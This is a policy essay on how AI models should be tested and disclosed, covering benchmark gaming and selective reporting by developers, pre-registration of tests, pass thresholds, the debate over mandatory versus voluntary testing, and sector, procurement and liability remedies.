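A buyer can trust a test with secret questions if the method is public, but can't learn much from a pass when the method is secret too. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House had not released the document, the measures or the starting date.

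### Standards that take years and models that change in months

The Commission requested European standards in May 2023, and the new target is late 2026, about three and a half years later. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 in that time. A standard that names particular benchmarks is therefore likely to be out of date when it appears, because most models may by then get nearly every question right.

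The standard could set the method and leave a smaller body to replace the questions every few months. The method would require questions drawn from real use, a limit fixed in advance and checked reference answers, all of which will still make sense for next year's models. But even a method can depend on a product that disappears. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups, describes a test of models that recommend houses to buyers. The alliance found it a significant problem that a supplier might retire the model used as a judge and so break the whole test. It recommends a documented plan for replacing the judge.

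### Training for the test and choosing the results

Once customers or regulators rely on a test, developers have a reason to train for it. This can be the test's purpose, as when a penalty for wrong answers leads developers to train models to admit ignorance. It does harm when it raises scores without improving the skill being tested. The NFHA letter warns that a test without checks for discrimination can become a target for developers and lead them to build systems that discriminate on a large scale. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but developers can still concentrate on the kinds of question the test contains.

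Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of an assistant, all truly 90% accurate, and tests each on 1,000 new questions. The scores will vary by chance, and the best score will average about 91.8%. A buyer who sees only that score will expect nearly a fifth fewer errors than the assistant makes. Something like this has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4.

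Medicine faced a similar problem with drug trials and responded with public registers, in which researchers describe a trial before it starts. Magesh and colleagues voluntarily registered their study in advance. A standard could require suppliers to register each test they intend to advertise and then publish the result, good or bad. This wouldn't reveal unregistered internal tests, but it would stop a supplier from presenting the best of 20 attempts as if it were the only one.

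### Pass marks for different uses

An error rate of 5% may be fine for an assistant that drafts letters for a clerk to correct, but it would be 50 times the health insurer's limit for serious errors. A single legal pass mark would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and suppliers would probably treat it as good enough for every use.

In the European solution, the supplier sets a suitable threshold beforehand. This avoids this problem but lets the supplier choose a threshold that is easy to meet. Publishing the threshold with the result would help, because buyers could see that one assistant passed with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and another with a threshold of 1 in 50. A member who never sees these thresholds would still depend on the insurer to consider the difference.

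### Arguments over mandatory testing

Gary Marcus, whose early tests of ChatGPT's counting appeared above, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI should undergo a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. The best argument for such a rule is that the people harmed by an error often didn't choose the product. The insurer picks the assistant, but a member can go without treatment because the assistant wrongly said it wasn't covered. If testing is voluntary, a company that expects to fail has the most reason to skip it, and a company that delays its launch to test properly may lose customers to one that doesn't.

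Buyers could treat the absence of a published result as a bad sign, but only if they know that a suitable test exists and are able to wait for a supplier that has taken it. Lawyers could have seen Thomson Reuters's refusal to give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool as a bad sign, but few would have known about the refusal if the researchers had not reported it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has long argued against making innovators ask permission first. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that rules based on the worst imaginable outcome also prevent many of the best ones, and that society should usually deal with harms as they arise. Delaying a useful system can itself cause harm. Suppose the insurer's telephone staff make 2 serious errors in 1,000 answers and the assistant would make 1. At 20,000 answers a month, a six-month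 wait for approval would then lead to 120 extra serious errors.

This calculation is a strong objection to slow approval but a weaker one to testing, because nobody knows whether the assistant is better than the staff until someone has measured both. Thierer's preference for dealing with harms later also assumes that people notice them. People notice when a chatbot insults customers, but they often miss the harm when a member accepts a wrong answer.

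Another good argument against mandatory tests is that today's tests can contain errors. If a law had required τ-bench before researchers repaired its faulty airline tasks, airlines would have had to prefer a worse model, and correcting the mistake might have required amending the law. Mandatory tests also burden small suppliers more, because they spread the cost over fewer customers.

These objections apply mainly to a compulsory pass mark. They are much weaker against a duty to publish how a company tested its product, which version it tested and every result, because a faulty test does less damage when outsiders can see and criticise it. On present evidence, I think a duty to disclose is justified for uses in which mistakes can seriously harm people, and a legal pass mark is justified only where a regulator knows the task well enough to defend the threshold it sets.

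### Sector rules, purchasing conditions and liability

Many people want something between a general mandate and purely voluntary testing. The NFHA and its co-signers asked NIST for a stricter tier in fields such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. This tier would include separate results for groups that discrimination law protects, documented human oversight, and mandatory monitoring after release. The groups also want human review alongside automated benchmarks, because manual checks in the NFHA's housing test found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a regulator or legislator would have to make these proposals binding.

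Sector rules can draw on what regulators already know. A health insurance regulator, for example, understands the harm a wrong answer about coverage can do. Utah's prescription pilots, which use stages of physician review for a specific product, show how such rules can work. Sector rules fit general chatbots poorly, because the same chatbot may answer questions about medicines, mortgages and job applications.

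Large buyers can require tests without a new law. In March 2026, NIST's centre agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, test the AI systems on its shared platform for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for assessing systems before use and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. Suppliers that want federal contracts will have a strong reason to cooperate. A small insurer has less influence on its own, but several could agree on the same contract terms, including notice of updates and access to every test result.

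Liability makes the company pay after an error. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer could face a similar dispute if its assistant promises cover that the plan excludes, so it would have a reason to test the assistant beforehand.

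Regulators can also act against false advertising. *Purpose of evaluation*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argues that checking a product against the seller's own claims is more likely to give a clear yes or no, and that consumer protection law often provides a remedy if a claim is false. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. The settlement requires Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure. Under the zero-failure rule, the company would have needed to test nearly 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support its claim.

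This approach doesn't work against a seller that makes no measurable claims, and a company might respond by advertising less precisely. Lawsuits also depend on somebody discovering the mistake, which is unlikely when a member is wrongly told "not covered" and accepts it.
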